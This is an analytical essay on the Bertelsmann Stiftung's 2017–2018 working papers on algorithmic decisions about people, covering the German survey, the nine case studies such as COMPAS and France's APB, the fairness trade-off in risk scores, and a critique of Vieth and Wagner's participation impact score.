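# The Bertelsmann Stiftung's first studies of algorithmic decisions about people: the Impuls Algorithmenethik papers of 2017 and 2018

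## The project and its case for a German debate

The Bertelsmann Stiftung is a German foundation in Gütersloh. Reinhard Mohn, who built up the Bertelsmann media group, founded it in 1977, and it mostly runs its own projects instead of giving grants. In 2017 it started a project on software that assesses people, such as programs that sift job applicants, rate borrowers or estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The project soon took the name "Ethik der Algorithmen" (Ethics of Algorithms) and published its numbered working papers as the series Impuls Algorithmenethik. *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten* ("When machines assess people"; Lischka and Klingel 2017) opened the series in May 2017 with nine international cases.

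Ralph Müller-Eiselt, the senior expert on the foundation's digitalisation taskforce, ran the project with Konrad Lischka, a taskforce member and the project manager. They co-signed the forewords to the first two papers. Lischka also co-wrote the first paper, so the argument for the project and the evidence for it came partly from the same person.

Müller-Eiselt and Lischka chose the working-paper format because the field was moving fast and they considered their results provisional. The Creative Commons licence (CC BY-SA 3.0 DE) lets anyone copy, change and republish the text if they credit the source, mark their changes and share the result under the same terms. They hoped that people would use the case studies in workshops. For the second paper, they also asked readers to extend the method, try it on real cases and criticise it.

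### Eight papers and who wrote them

Eight numbered papers came out between May 2017 and July 2018. Foundation staff wrote or co-wrote five. Lischka worked on three of these: the case studies, a paper on public discourse with Christian Stöcker, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Lösungspanorama* (2018), an overview of possible remedies written with Julia Krüger. *Was Deutschland über Algorithmen weiß und denkt* (Fischer and Petersen, 2018) reported a population survey, and *Gütekriterien für algorithmische Prozesse* (Rohde, 2018) compared three English-language catalogues of principles for algorithms. Outside experts wrote the other three papers: Vieth and Wagner (2017), in *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet* ("Participation, calculated"), the computer scientist Katharina Zweig, and the legal scholars Stephan Dreyer and Wolfgang Schulz.

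| No. | Authors | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lischka and Klingel | May 2017 | Nine international cases of software that assesses people |
| 2 | Vieth and Wagner | June 2017 | A score for possible effects on participation |
| 3 | Lischka and Stöcker | 2017 | Algorithms and public discourse |
| 4 | Zweig | 2018, by May | Sources of error and who is responsible for them |
| 5 | Dreyer and Schulz | 2018, by May | What the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does about automated decisions |
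| 6 | Krüger and Lischka | May 2018 | Overview of remedies |
| 7 | Fischer and Petersen | May 2018 | Survey of the German population |
| 8 | Rohde | July 2018 | Strengths and weaknesses of three sets of principles |

People often confuse who wrote nos. 1 and 4, which have similar titles. Lischka and Klingel wrote *Wenn Maschinen Menschen bewerten*, and Zweig wrote *Wo Maschinen irren können* ("Where machines can err"). Some citations of Zweig's paper add Sarah Fischer and Lischka as co-authors, but the foundation's own publications do not. Rohde lists Zweig alone, and so does the bibliography of *Wie Deutschland über Algorithmen schreibt* (2021), a later study by Fischer herself and Puschmann. What Fischer and Lischka contributed to Zweig's paper is less clear.

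### ADM processes and participation

Algorithmic decision-making (ADM) involves more than an algorithm. Vieth and Wagner define an ADM process as collecting data, analysing them, interpreting the output and deriving a decision or recommendation from it. The algorithm may decide alone or only assist a person who decides. Lischka and Klingel also examine the consequences of each process.

The foreword to Vieth and Wagner's paper gives the example of a motor insurer that sets premiums by how its customers drive. A device records speed and braking, software turns the record into a score, and someone at the company has decided which scores raise the premium. The customer then pays more, drives differently or gives up the car. All of this is one ADM process, and a flaw can occur at any step, so correcting the formula won't fix a badly chosen price threshold.

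The project judges such processes by the standard of participation (in German, *Teilhabe*). Vieth and Wagner define this as the equal inclusion of individuals and organisations in political decisions, and a fair share for everyone in social, cultural and economic development. That share extends to housing, health care, education, work and leisure. Participation in both senses requires that everyone have at least a minimum of material means, and Vieth and Wagner hold the state and the community responsible for continually enabling people to use their chances.

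Under this demanding definition, critics can object even to a process that predicts accurately. The insurer might price the risk of an accident correctly and still make a car unaffordable for someone who needs one to get to work. The definition is also so broad that almost any software falls under it in some way, and by itself it offers no way to decide which systems to examine first. Vieth and Wagner devised their score to address this problem.

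### Software without a mind of its own

In the foreword to Lischka and Klingel, Müller-Eiselt and Lischka wrote that ADM processes had been sorting people for years without much argument about whether the procedures were fair or whether anyone could check and correct them. They suggested science fiction as one possible reason, because people who hear "artificial intelligence" think of HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, or of Wintermute in William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Unlike those characters, the programs in the case studies have no intentions or consciousness. Each does one specialised job, yet such programs already influenced court rulings, loans, university places, police deployment and how much attention a caller gets on a customer hotline.

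This explanation for the silence was a guess that the foundation's survey could not test. Fischer and Petersen asked about "algorithms" rather than "AI" so that respondents would not picture software as clever as a human. They distinguished the two rather oddly, describing algorithms as following steps set in advance and AI as learning patterns from data. Vieth and Wagner more sensibly count learning systems as algorithms too.

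Fischer and Petersen's description of AI is also out of date. They wrote that a chess program would need complete retraining before it could play Monopoly, but general-purpose models have since made that example obsolete. Their argument that software need not be intelligent to have a large effect on society has held up better. They cited COMPAS, the American system that rates offenders' risk of reoffending, which they said used fairly simple algorithms.

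### Why Germany, and why 2017

The practical case for a German debate was that other countries, above all the United States, had dealt with algorithmic decisions first. According to Lischka and Klingel's foreword, automated procedures in the United States and Britain assessed up to 70 percent of job applicants before a person saw their applications. Judges in nine US states received software-generated risk scores in criminal cases. The FBI compared pictures of offenders with 411 million driving-licence, passport and visa photographs. The White House under Barack Obama had published a report on the challenges involved.

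Müller-Eiselt and Lischka gave three examples to show that Germany was behind other countries in using ADM. German courts used no ADM risk scores. Only 60 of the country's 1,000 largest companies used computerised procedures to select applicants in 2016. Border control used automated face recognition at only seven airports, in the EasyPASS passport gates. Germans could therefore study mistakes made abroad while they could still choose how to use algorithms.

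They also wanted people to discuss whether ADM should be used at all in some areas. Where a society has decided to pool its risks, they argued, ADM must not shift those risks back to individuals. Statutory health insurance is the obvious German example, though they did not name it. An accurate enough forecast of who will fall ill would make it easy to charge each member according to their own risk, and greater accuracy would make the problem worse.

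The evidence that Germany lagged is too thin for the argument. Müller-Eiselt and Lischka cite no source for the statement about courts. Their airport count comes from a Federal Police page of 2015, and the hiring figure covers only large firms. More importantly, these are three uses in which Germany happened to trail. Lischka and Klingel observe a page later that ADM was spreading in Germany too, and mention forecasts of where crimes will occur. Credit scoring was older still, and by 2014 a dispute over how much a credit bureau must disclose had already reached the Federal Court of Justice. So the choice was still open for the courts and largely open in hiring, but already partly closed in credit. The claim that Germany was late to the discussion is better supported. In July 2018 Rohde still found that debate about ethical requirements for algorithms took place mainly in English.

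### What Germans knew and what they read

The foundation also paid for a survey to find out whether the German public knew enough about algorithms to debate them. The Institut für Demoskopie Allensbach, a polling institute, put twelve questions about algorithms into a larger survey. Its interviewers spoke face to face with 1,221 people aged 16 and over between 5 and 18 January 2018. They filled quotas for region, sex, age and occupation, and the institute weighted the results because it had deliberately oversampled eastern Germany. Fischer and Petersen give a statistical error of about three percentage points, although such a figure strictly applies only to random samples.

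After a short explanation, 72 percent of respondents remembered having come across the word "algorithm" before, but only 10 percent said they knew fairly precisely how algorithms work. Fifty-five percent knew that algorithms choose online advertisements, 35 percent that they may preselect job applicants, and 18 percent that the justice system uses them to assess the risk of reoffending. Fischer and Petersen treat the low figures as a lack of knowledge. This is a little unfair for the last figure, because German courts did not use algorithms this way, and respondents who had never heard of it were unaware of an American practice.

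Eighteen percent of respondents thought decisions based on algorithms bring more opportunities than risks, and 36 percent thought they bring more risks. The remaining 46 percent were undecided, where pollsters normally expect 10 to 20 percent. People sounded much surer about control. Some 79 percent preferred human decisions to automated ones, 63 percent wanted stricter controls, and 73 percent favoured a ban on decisions that algorithms take alone. A majority, 57 percent, would have handed warehouse management over to computers completely, but 49 percent wanted no algorithm involved in the preselection of job applicants.

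Fischer and Petersen included an experiment to test how firm these views were. They asked half the sample how strongly algorithms would influence their daily lives in ten years, and then showed them 16 cards describing current uses. The other half saw the cards before answering. In the first group, 48 percent expected a strong or very strong influence, compared with 61 percent in the second. Fischer and Petersen reasoned that the answers would hardly have differed so much if the public had already argued the matter through, and they call most of the attitudes they recorded spontaneous reactions. The same caution applies to the large majorities for control, because an interviewer had just briefed the respondents.

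Allensbach repeated the survey in 2020 and again for a third report, the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *More knowledge but still no clear standpoint* (2022), whose title summarizes the result.

For the 2021 media study, Fischer and Puschmann gathered about 18,000 texts published between January 2005 and June 2020 in national newspapers and on specialist websites. They used a topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, to identify 18 relevant themes. Human coders then read a random sample of 150 press articles, 150 articles from specialist sites and 1,000 tweets. The coders agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.824 (1 means perfect agreement).

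Economic themes made up 42.5 percent of the coverage, social and political themes 31.5 percent and technical themes 26 percent. Of the 300 articles, 112 quoted someone from business, 20 a politician and 12 a representative of civil society. Four articles mentioned education. Opportunities were the main theme in 42 percent of the articles and risks in 12 percent. A third of the articles recommended some course of action, usually that people should learn more about the technology. Far fewer proposed supervision or regulation.

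Fischer and Puschmann conclude that civil society needs to be heard more. This conclusion suits the foundation, which is itself a civil society organisation with views on the subject. The sample also overrepresents specialist sites, which supplied half of the articles the coders read but little more than a quarter of the whole collection. These sites include several trade outlets for the IT industry and a blog devoted to Google. Their overrepresentation cannot explain the whole imbalance, because the newspapers were mostly positive as well and civil society appeared more often on the specialist sites.

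The findings of the two studies do not fit together easily. Fischer and Puschmann assume that media coverage shapes what people think of new technology. Yet the coverage was positive, while twice as many Germans in 2018 saw mainly risks as saw mainly opportunities. They explain this by saying that good news about business does little for public trust, which may be right, but they did not test it.

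Both studies describe the German debate, but neither can show that the Impuls papers changed it. Allensbach had not asked its questions before the first paper appeared. Fischer and Puschmann counted speakers by type, such as business or politics, and did not trace where those speakers got their ideas.

### From Ethics of Algorithms to reframe[Tech]

The project moved from analysis towards instructions. In 2019 it worked with the think tank iRights.Lab to publish the Algo.Rules, a set of rules for designing algorithmic systems, and guides for developers and public officials followed. Then the foundation closed Ethics of Algorithms and started a successor with a larger team, "reframe[Tech] – Algorithms for the Common Good". Müller-Eiselt and Lischka had called for a debate in 2017, but the Bertelsmann Stiftung now said that discussing ethics was not enough, because in practice people still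 often dismissed the risks, and companies were developing key technologies almost exclusively for profit and efficiency.

The successor project was still running in 2026. It supplies analyses and proposals to policymakers, public administrations and public-interest organisations, and its senior expert is Sarah Fischer, co-author of the 2018 survey. Generative AI has changed the project's work. When the Bertelsmann Stiftung revised the project's strategy, it wrote that staff once had to explain why the technology mattered at all, and that they now try to keep the discussion from revolving around generative AI alone. The new titles on the Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Publikationen* page for 2026 cover subjects quite different from courtroom risk scores. One explains to local authorities how to use the EU Data Act to obtain outside data for planning and emergencies, and another argues for decentralised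 social media.

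## Nine international cases of software that assesses people

Lischka and Klingel describe all nine cases in the same order. After a short summary, they state what the software produces, which data it uses and how it gets from the data to a result. They then discuss the consequences for people, any existing evaluations, and the opportunities and risks. They added a section on a German parallel where they knew of one, as in the last five cases.

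From each case they also draw one demand for future ADM processes.

| Case | Where | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores for reoffending, such as COMPAS | United States | Ensure falsifiability, so that wrong forecasts can come to light |
| Police list of people at risk of gun violence | Chicago | Ensure proper use |
| Forecasts of lead poisoning in children | Chicago | Check that the measures taken can solve the problem |
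| Poverty maps from satellite photographs | Five African countries | Measure social concepts correctly |
| FBI face recognition | United States | Evaluate comprehensively |
| Online personality tests for job applicants | United States, Britain | Keep a diversity of ADM processes |
| Allocation of university places (APB) | France | Make independent checks possible |
| Forecasts of where burglaries will occur | United States, Europe | Consider interactions with society |
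| Credit scoring | United States | Prevent misuse for other purposes |

The cases are more varied than the collection's title suggests. The satellite poverty maps rate villages rather than individual people, and the French system made no forecasts. Two of the systems were not yet in use in May 2017. Chicago's health department was still validating the lead forecasts, and the poverty maps were a research result, so any account of the consequences of these two systems is speculative.

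### COMPAS and the check in Broward County

According to Lischka and Klingel, COMPAS bases its ratings of offenders on 137 questions, with answers taken from police files and from the defendant. The questions include whether a parent was ever in jail, how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs, and whether a hungry person has a right to steal. The software converts the answers into scores from 1 to 10 for various risks and for needs such as help with addiction.

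Each score ranks a person against a norm group of 7,381 offenders in American prisons, whom the manufacturer, Northpointe, assessed in 2004 and 2005. Northpointe divided the group's results into tenths, so a score of 8 for reoffending means that the person's result falls in the eighth tenth from the bottom. It doesn't mean an 80 percent chance of reoffending. The manual calls scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high.

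How the software weighs the answers is secret. A correction to the figure of 137 came too late for the paper. In 2018 the company, by then trading as equivant, stated in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk score has only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions concern needs.

Police in Wisconsin arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 in a car used in a shooting. He pleaded guilty to evading the police, and the judge sentenced him to eight and a half years in prison, explaining that the COMPAS software had identified him as a high risk to the community. Lischka and Klingel leave out the appeal. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing in July 2016, ten months before their paper came out (*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

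Their main evidence on how well COMPAS works comes from ProPublica, an American newsroom funded by foundations. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains how its reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, kept those assessed before trial, and matched them with later criminal records. The reporters had two full years of data for 7,214 of these people. They counted every score above "low" as a forecast of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

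Of the people COMPAS flagged in this sense, 61 percent reoffended. The figure was similar for Black defendants (63 percent) and white defendants (59 percent), but the mistakes affected the two groups very differently. COMPAS had flagged 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who did not. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

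Lischka and Klingel get some of this wrong. They call 61 percent slightly better than chance, which would be fair only if half of the defendants had reoffended. Only 45 percent did, so flagging people at random would have been right about 45 percent of the time. They also write that the count included minor regulatory offences, although ProPublica excluded traffic tickets and some violations of municipal rules. Finally, they describe the wrongly flagged people as having a "high" score, when many had a medium one. This last error does not weaken the finding, because the racial gap grew when the reporters counted only high scores.

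### The defence, and why both sides could be right

The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* in the journal *Federal Probation* in September 2016. They objected that the reporters had tested people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had developed the scale for people on probation or parole. They also said the reporters had merged three risk levels into two, treated a difference in average scores as proof of bias, ignored the established standards for testing bias, and read too much into a result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

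The last criticism is fair, given a sample of more than 10,000. The first is weaker than it looks, because Broward County did use the scale before trial, and an evaluation of an ADM process should test how the authorities use it.

Flores and colleagues' own analysis of the same data is more important. Police rearrested 29 percent of white and 35 percent of Black defendants with low scores, 53 and 56 percent of those with medium scores, and 73 and 75 percent of those with high scores. A given risk level therefore corresponded to nearly the same rearrest rate in both groups. The only sentence Lischka and Klingel quote from the article attributes racial differences in reoffending to defendants' behaviour and the justice system. They omit the figures, which makes the defence of the software look weaker than it was.

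Northpointe made a similar argument in equivant's *Response to ProPublica*, and ProPublica stood by its findings. The two sides disagreed mainly about which standard of fairness to apply, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) puts it, and neither had miscalculated. One standard requires that a flag be equally reliable for every group. The other requires that people who will not reoffend run the same risk of being wrongly flagged, whatever their group.

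A constructed example shows why these two standards conflict. There are two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 50 percent of the first group and 25 percent of the second go on to reoffend. In both groups, the software flags 60 percent of the future reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
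| Reoffenders with a flag | 300 | 150 |
| Everyone with a flag | 500 | 250 |
| False positives | 200 | 100 |
| False positives as a share of non-reoffenders | 40% | 13.3% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, yet someone in group A who will never reoffend is three times as likely to get one. If a court wanted to equalise the false positive rates, it could have the software flag another 200 non-reoffenders in group B. Both rates would then be 40 percent, but only 150 of the 450 flags in group B would be right. A judge would have to read the same flag as a 60 percent risk in one group and 33 percent in the other.

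The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that this holds generally. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, connects the quantities in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR is the share of reoffenders whom the software misses, and FPR is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. The equation gives an FPR of 1 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 40 percent, for group A and 1/3 × 2/3 × 0.6, or 13.3 percent, for group B. If two groups differ in p but have the same PPV, they cannot have both the same FPR and the same FNR unless the software makes no mistakes. In the Broward data p was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so some imbalance in the error rates was unavoidable once the flags were equally reliable.

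Lischka and Klingel recognise this conflict, and it is probably the most valuable part of their COMPAS chapter, but they describe it loosely. They say that the two definitions exclude each other without adding that this is true only when reoffending rates differ. They also present the first definition as the view that every Black person should probably get a higher score because Black people reoffend more often. Equal reliability does not require this, and COMPAS does not take race as an input.

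They conclude that society should have chosen between the definitions before courts used the software, since otherwise a few developers make the choice. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) disputes the premise, arguing that the proofs mostly show that several flawed criteria are incompatible, not that there is a deeper limit on fair software. If so, it makes more sense to look for better criteria than to choose between bad ones, though someone would still have to decide which criteria are better.

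These data count a new arrest as reoffending, which creates another problem that statistics cannot settle. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 51 and 39 percent comes from policing. A score can then be equally reliable at predicting arrests and still be unfair as a measure of crime.

Courts still use such scores after nearly a decade of argument. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes their use by courts and parole boards across the United States. COMPAS itself is still around. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a draft prepared for a jail in New Mexico, examines its accuracy there over four years. The dispute over fairness also continues, though *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) now treats it as a textbook example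 in which both parties were right.

### Asymmetric learning

The demand that Lischka and Klingel attach to COMPAS concerns asymmetric learning, in which outcomes can show that decisions were too lenient but not that they were too harsh. Suppose that judges tend to send people with high scores to prison and people with low scores home on probation. If a low-scoring person commits a crime, everyone can see that the forecast was wrong. But a high-scoring person who would have stayed out of trouble has no chance to prove it in prison.

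The problem gets worse if prison itself makes people more likely to reoffend, for instance through the company they keep there. The high score then helps cause the crime it predicted. If developers later train the software on those records, the mistake becomes part of its data. Lischka and Klingel suggest leaving the algorithm unchanged and responding to a high score with closely supervised probation, which gives the person a chance to prove the score wrong.

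The mechanism is plausible, but they assume rather than show that it operated in COMPAS. The norm group they describe dates from 2004 and 2005, which hardly suggests a system that constantly learns from its own results. In Broward County, many of the supposedly hidden mistakes were visible. ProPublica could count 1,282 people whom COMPAS had flagged but who did not reoffend within two years, because they had been free for enough of that time.

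The personality tests for job applicants fit the idea better. Kyle Behm, an engineering student who had been treated for bipolar disorder, applied for minimum-wage jobs with seven employers and failed a similar online test at each. If Behm had then excelled elsewhere, none of the seven would have learned of its mistake, and a wrong rejection does an employer little harm when applicants are plentiful. Many employers also buy their tests from the same few suppliers, so one error can shut a person out of much of the job market. Lischka and Klingel therefore use the case to demand diversity.

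### Chicago's list

From 2013 the Chicago police used software to draw up a Strategic Subject List of people with criminal records. By 2016 the list contained about 1,400 names, each with a score from 1 to 500 for the risk of being involved in a shooting or murder, as perpetrator or victim. The police kept the ten variables used to calculate the scores secret. Officers, often accompanied by social workers who offered help, visited about 1,300 people with high scores. Every officer could look up the scores.

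The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, evaluated the first year. Only 3 of the 405 people murdered between March 2013 and March 2014 had been on the list. The researchers found no effect on gun violence, but people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Officers had received no practical guidance on how to use the names, and some may have used them as leads for solving cases. Lischka and Klingel conclude that the police turned a prevention tool into one for investigation because that was the work they were used to.

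Only 3 of the 405 murder victims were on the list, so it could have prevented very few murders, however good the help was. This does not show that the software ranked people badly. If the list had been as long then as in 2016, 3 deaths among 1,400 people would be roughly 14 times the murder rate for the whole city of 2.7 million. That is far higher than a random selection would be expected to produce, but it is little evidence of whether the software beat an officer's own guess.

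In May 2016 the police reported much better figures. They said that more than 70 percent of the people shot that year, and more than 80 percent of those arrested over shootings, had been on the list. Nobody independent had checked these figures, and the second is partly circular if officers were looking for suspects on the list. RAND calculated that the city would save 21 lives in a year with 468 murders, even if the forecasts were ten times as good and the interventions five times as effective. Chicago's police stopped using the list in November 2019.

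### France's university places

Admission Post-Bac (APB) allocated places at French state universities from 2009. In 2015 it dealt with about 740,000 school leavers and more than 11,000 courses, and 60 percent of applicants got their first choice. An applicant could rank up to 24 courses. If a course had enough places, there was nothing to decide. If it had too few, APB sorted the applicants in this order:

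1. Those who had finished school in the same education district (*académie*) as the university came first.
2. Next came the relative preference, which is the course's position on the applicant's list after removing all courses with places to spare.
3. Then came the absolute preference, the position on the full list.
4. A lottery settled any remaining ties.

An applicant who put an uncrowded history course first and a crowded law course second had an absolute preference of 2 for law but a relative preference of 1. Once APB made an offer, it deleted every choice lower on the list.

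A pupils' association, Droits des lycéens, asked for the source code in January 2016. The education ministry held it back until that year's deadlines had passed, to avoid worrying applicants. In June it published a diagram that nobody could check, citing the danger of hackers and 250 pages of incomprehensible code. After several lawsuits, it mailed a paper copy of the code in October without explaining the variables. The association put the pages on the software platform GitHub and asked volunteers to help decipher them.

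The effect of the first rule was visible without the code. Leïla Frouillou, a researcher at the Sorbonne, found that pupils from Créteil and Versailles, near Paris, had much better chances of getting into the capital's elite universities than pupils from Marseille or Lyon, whatever their qualifications. Lischka and Klingel infer that APB selected by wealth, since housing around Paris is expensive and some parents moved into a favoured district shortly before the final exams. This inference goes a bit further than the evidence. Frouillou's comparison establishes a regional advantage, and the Créteil district includes Seine-Saint-Denis, one of the poorest parts of mainland France, so the rule favoured some poor pupils too.

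The case also shows that openness can have drawbacks. When applicants learned the rules, they moved crowded courses up their lists to avoid being given a safer offer instead, which made those courses look even more crowded. Lischka and Klingel concede that this may be a reason to prefer independent audits to publishing every detail. They still reject the ministry's secrecy, and they are right to, because the priority for local applicants was a political decision that the public could not properly debate while the code was unpublished. In 2018 France replaced APB with Parcoursup, which ended the lottery and had the courses rank applicants.

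### The remaining five

The FBI's face recognition system returned up to 50 candidates for each photograph of a suspect. In the FBI's tests, lists of 50 included the right person 86 percent of the time, against a target of 85 percent. The FBI did not test the shorter lists that the system produced by default. It also did not test how often the system proposed an innocent person, arguing that the names were only suggestions, but Lischka and Klingel report that such a suggestion was enough to start an investigation.

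In the lead-poisoning case, researchers had excellent data for predicting which homes were dangerous: 2.5 million blood tests from about a million children and 120,000 house inspections. But Chicago had only eleven inspectors and three nurses for this work in 2015, less than a quarter of its 2010 staff. A better ranking of houses would help them choose where to go first, but it might also distract from the staff cuts.

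The satellite maps are the most hopeful example. A neural network learned to estimate household wealth from features such as roads and roofing materials. In Rwanda, its estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with survey results, compared with 0.62 for estimates from mobile phone data. Lischka and Klingel attribute part of the success to the fact that development experts had long agreed on how to measure poverty, so the developers did not have to invent a definition.

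Burglary forecasts are based on the observation that one break-in makes others nearby more likely. The German program Precobs marks squares of 250 by 250 metres where police should patrol more. Employees of the American supplier PredPol reported that their software predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as human analysts did, but they compared it with only four analysts. An independent trial of other software found no benefit, and nobody knew whether burglars went elsewhere. Baden-Württemberg, one of the German states that tried Precobs, stopped using it in 2019.

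Finally, American credit scores had spread far beyond lending, so a disadvantage in one part of life carried over into others. In a 2012 survey, 47 percent of personnel departments used them to choose among at least some applicants. A below-average score could also raise a driver's insurance by as much as 1,301 dollars a year, however well the person drove.

### What nine cases can support

Lischka and Klingel took their facts from journalists, auditors, company manuals and academic papers, and measured nothing themselves. This let two people cover nine systems but left them dependent on what others had looked at. The drawback shows in their mistakes about COMPAS and in the Chicago chapter, which puts figures from 2013 and 2016 side by side although they may concern quite different lists.

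The paper acknowledges that its analysis of the risks was possible only because outsiders had examined the systems. Outsiders tend to examine systems that look suspicious, and this also shaped the selection. The nine cases are therefore good evidence that certain failures happen, but not of how often. Six are wholly or mainly American, and some of the harm depends on American conditions, such as the use of credit scores in hiring.

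The table pairs each case with one demand, which makes it easy to remember but a little misleading. Secrecy was a problem with COMPAS, the Chicago list, the job tests and credit scoring, yet the demand for independent checks appears only beside APB. Lischka and Klingel admit that the faults usually occur together, but they say less about how the demands can conflict. For instance, a greater diversity of systems gives rejected applicants more chances, but it also leaves auditors with more systems to check.

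The foundation published the study in English for readers abroad as *When Machines Judge People* (Lischka and Klingel, 2017), and its own site, reframetech, reprinted the paper's list of opportunities and risks. There is less evidence that outsiders used the nine demands. Poguntke (2017), in *Algorithmen für alles*, a talk given that September, listed all nine with credit to the foundation and discussed two of them, falsifiability and misuse. The slide about reoffending showed a high score leading to prison and prison leading to a higher risk of relapse, but omitted the assumption with which Lischka and Klingel had introduced that chain.

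## A score for how strongly a system can affect participation

Vieth and Wagner devised a score from 0 to 14, the participation impact potential (TWP, from the German *Teilhabewirkungspotenzial*). The score is 10.5 for software that forecasts burglaries for the police and 2.5 for a motor insurer that prices by driving style. In the foreword to *Teilhabe, ausgerechnet*, Müller-Eiselt and Lischka compare the same two cases and imagine a reader who finds the insurer more threatening because it watches every customer.

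A high score means that a process could strongly affect participation, for better or worse, and should be examined more closely. Vieth and Wagner argue that such a process should meet higher standards, and that its possible benefits are also a reason to study it. A regulator with time for only one thorough review would choose a process that scores 11 over one that scores 3.

### Two filters and seven criteria

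The formula is short:

TWP = VA1 × VA2 × (A1 + A2 + SE1 + SE2 + K1 + K2 + K3)

VA1 and VA2 are filters, and each is either 0 or 1. They multiply everything else, so if either is 0, the whole score is 0.

The first filter keeps only algorithms that a computer carries out. Vieth and Wagner leave out algorithms such as a paper questionnaire or a script for a benefits clerk to concentrate on cases that raise new questions. The second filter keeps only processes that assess people, or characteristics and products clearly attributed to them. This removes factory controls and the software that decides which lift goes to which floor. They concede that it also removes some cases that matter, such as Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions.

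A process that passes both filters gets between 0 and 2 points on each of seven criteria, in steps of half a point. The letters in the criteria's labels stand for the German words for actors (A), social embedding (SE) and consequences (K).

| Criterion | What raises the score | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Competition | The operator has few or no rivals, or holds state power | Nobody can get a visa from a competitor of the state |
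| A2 Dependence | People cannot easily switch or do without | A freelancer's ratings stay behind on the old platform |
| SE1 Self-determination | The software decides in practice, even if a person signs off | Content moderators work too fast to weigh each case |
| SE2 Adaptation | People treat the results as authoritative or change their behaviour to suit them | Twitter's "trending topics" |
| K1 Reach | The process affects many people | One hiring program comes to dominate an industry |
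| K2 System change | The process undermines principles such as solidarity | Public health insurance starts to charge by individual factors |
| K3 Discrimination | The process disadvantages a group, or could | Google showed men more advertisements for highly paid jobs |

For some criteria, Vieth and Wagner explain what separates one point from two. Weak competition gets 1 point, and a monopoly or oligopoly gets 2. For adaptation, a process gets 1 if it has social authority and 2 if users strongly adapt their behaviour to it. For reach, they say only that more people means more points and give no numbers, so two raters could agree that a program affects 50,000 people and still score it differently.

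The paper bases its standard for the consequences on Germany's general anti-discrimination law, which covers access to work, training, education, health care and housing, among other things. The English edition, *Calculated participation*, calls the score PIP and labels the three consequences C1 to C3.

### The four worked examples

Vieth and Wagner try the method on four cases.

| | Spell-checking | Predictive policing | Platform work | Telematics car insurance |
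|---|---|---|---|---|
| VA1 Digital | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| VA2 Assesses people | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A1 Competition | – | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 Dependence | – | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| SE1 Self-determination | – | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| SE2 Adaptation | – | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| K1 Reach | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| K2 System change | – | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| K3 Discrimination | – | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **TWP** | **0** | **10.5** | **7.5** | **2.5** |

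Predictive policing gets the maximum score for competition because the police act for a state with a monopoly on force, and for dependence because everyone needs security. The 0.5 is low because officers keep at least some freedom to decide. Reach is only 1 because the software was still used only in a few pilot projects in cities.

Platform work means jobs that people get through services such as Uber or Amazon Mechanical Turk, where software assigns tasks and rates the workers. A1 is 0 because the platforms compete strongly, but a worker who leaves one may lose a reputation built up over years. System change scores 2 because platform work threatens employees' say in how companies are run. Reach is 0 because Vieth and Wagner could not estimate it quickly across so many industries.

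Telematics insurance scores low on almost every criterion because insurers compete and the tariff examined in the paper was voluntary and aimed at new drivers. The paper adds half a point because customers may be unable to take their digital driving record to another company, and another half because a tariff for beginners could discriminate by age. With only 2.5 points in total, the case could perhaps be left out of a closer investigation, according to the paper.

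### Where the method breaks down

The filters are the weakest part of the method. Vieth and Wagner let predictive policing through the second filter without giving a reason. Yet by their description, Precobs, the German burglary program, uses the time of a break-in, the kind of loot, the type of building and the burglar's technique. None of this is information about a known person, and the output is an area on a map. A rater could fairly answer that the program doesn't assess people, which would change the score from 10.5 to 0.

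One could defend including Precobs because it looks for the habits of serial burglars, who are people even if unidentified. One could also argue that extra patrols affect whoever lives in the marked area. This is the better reason to care about the software, but it concerns consequences, and the filter is based only on what the software assesses.

Spell-checking has the reverse problem. The second filter covers products clearly attributed to a person, and a letter is surely a product of whoever wrote it. If spell-checking passed, it would deserve 2 points for reach and one more for weak competition among word processors, and its total of 3 would put it above telematics insurance. Dropping the second filter would be simpler. Lifts and spell-checkers would score low on the seven criteria anyway, and burglary forecasts could no longer be excluded on a point of definition.

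Another problem is that a criterion a rater cannot assess quickly gets 0, the same as a criterion that does not apply. If platform work got 2 for reach, which seems reasonable for an international industry, its score would rise from 7.5 to 9.5. An operator who publishes nothing about how many people a system affects, or how it treats different groups, will tend to get a lower score and less scrutiny, which works against the method's purpose of finding cases worth investigating. Raters could instead give a range, such as 7.5 to 9.5 for platform work, to show how much they did not know.

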